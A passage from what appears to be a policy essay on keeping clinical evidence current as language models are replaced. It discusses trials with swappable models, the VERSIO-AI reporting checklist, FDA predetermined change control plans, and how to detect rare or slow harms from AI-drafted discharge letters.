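Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest two ways to keep medical trials current. Researchers could commit to the newest model available when they register their plan, and adapt as new ones appear. Or they could treat the model as a replaceable component and test the practice around it.

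In a trial of AI-drafted discharge letters, researchers could randomly assign half of a hospital group's wards to use AI drafts, which a doctor checks, while the other wards write letters in the usual way. During the eighteen-month trial, each new model that passes a fixed set of checks would replace the old one on the AI wards. At the end, the researchers would know whether patients do better on wards that use AI drafts under these rules, and they could continue the trial with the next model.

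An average across several models can hide a bad one. Suppose the share of patients who return to hospital is 2 points lower with the first model, 3 points lower with the second and 1 point higher with the third. If each model drafted a third of the letters, AI drafts look 1.3 points better overall, although the third model, which is now in use, is harmful. Researchers therefore have to record which model drafted each letter. Because each model has only a third of the data, the margins of error are about 1.7 times as wide as for all the letters combined.

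This trial design works best for harms that come from the practice of using AI rather than from a particular model. For example, doctors who rely on AI drafts may get worse at writing letters. If the decline builds up over several models, the trial could detect it, but a study of a single model could not. People could then decide that doctors should write some letters themselves, without knowing which model caused the decline.

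Better reporting costs much less than a new trial. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for researchers who test language models. They designed it to complement existing medical checklists by covering a common kind of study that those leave out, in which researchers try a named model on a practical task without a randomised trial. The current version, 1.2, is a candidate they opened for public comment.

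Such a checklist helps because results depend on the instructions researchers gave the model, the tools it could use and whether its extra reasoning was switched on, as well as on the model itself. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which, for some tasks, these choices made much more difference than the version of the model. If a paper records them, another team can repeat part of the study on the model's successor under the same conditions.

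A checklist works only if researchers follow it. CONSORT-AI, a standard for medical trials, already requires them to name the model version. Yet among the trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected, half of those that named a model gave too little detail in the title or abstract to identify the version. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce their checklist and funders to make grants conditional on it. They also want funders to provide access to models, which would help with another cause of old evidence. Even perfect reporting wouldn't make a study faster or show that its conclusion was right.

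### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can review changes to a device before the company makes them. A *predetermined change control plan* sets out which changes the company may make and how it will check them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA authorised heart-ultrasound software with such a plan in February 2020, and in its December 2024 guidance it asks for plans to have three parts. Influenza vaccine makers similarly change strains every year without inventing a new vaccine.

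Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans.

1. The *description of modifications* lists the permitted changes. The company may retrain the software on scans from new machines, but it may not add a second disease.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the company will retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. Here the test uses 2,000 stored scans that played no part in training, 400 of them with bleeding. A new version passes if the lower end of the 95% range for the share of bleeds it finds is at least 92%, and if false alarms don't increase.
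3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. Training on new machines might make the software worse on old ones, so the company must also report the results for each type of machine.

The first update finds 380 of the 400 bleeds, or 95%, with a range of roughly 93 to 97%, so it passes if false alarms haven't risen. The second finds 372, or 93%, but its range goes down to about 90.5%, so it fails and hospitals keep the previous version. The FDA did its slow work once, so each later decision takes only as long as the test.

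This suits the scan software because it does one job, takes one kind of input and gives answers that experts can check. The company can also list the changes it wants. A general model writes letters and code, gives advice and finds security flaws. Its developer can't list every way the next version will differ, and no set of 2,000 cases could represent all its uses. A plan for such a model would permit either very little or almost anything.

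A plan could still cover a product built on a general model. A company that sells discharge-letter software could agree to test each new Claude model on 2,000 stored cases before switching to it. Even if none of the 2,000 letters contained a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 670, by the rule of three. To deal with harms that take longer to appear, the plan would also have to require the company to follow up patients and return to the previous model if they did worse. The company can promise to switch back only if the developer still sells the previous model.

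### Which measures reach rare and slow harms

Most of these proposals speed up judgements that are already fairly quick. The table applies them to an error that occurs once in 100,000 letters and to a harm that takes six months to appear.

| Measure | Error in 1 of 100,000 letters | Harm after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay or 14-day wait | Little help | No help |
| Releases at least 210 days apart | More letters to learn from | Verdict arrives before the successor |
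| Automated tests, including during training | Helps if software can recognise the error | No help until somebody finds an early sign |
| Embedded evaluators | Can see internal incident reports, but METR can't see customer data | Can check whether the company follows up |
| A year or more of overlap | More letters to learn from | Leaves time to act on the verdict |
| Trials with a replaceable model | Only in an enormous trial | Helps most if successive models share the harm |
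| Complete reporting of versions and settings | Lets researchers combine studies | Links late outcomes to the right model |
| Change plans approved in advance | Too rare for an ordinary test set | Helps only if the plan requires follow-up |

Finding rare errors mainly takes a large number of letters, so hospitals can find them faster by working together. One hospital group that writes 500 letters a day needs 600 days to reach 300,000, while twenty groups of the same size need 30. The groups would have to use the same model, record its version and share the errors they find, and doctors would have to notice those errors. This could make the response time for a rare error shorter than the interval between Opus releases, without any change in Anthropic's release schedule.

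Even twenty hospital groups would need six months to measure six-month patient outcomes. If they start on release day and the model stays on sale for a year, they have about six months left to act on the results. They can keep using the model if patients do well, or warn users of its successor if patients do badly. If the developer withdraws the model after 60 days, the study can only inform choices about models it did not test.
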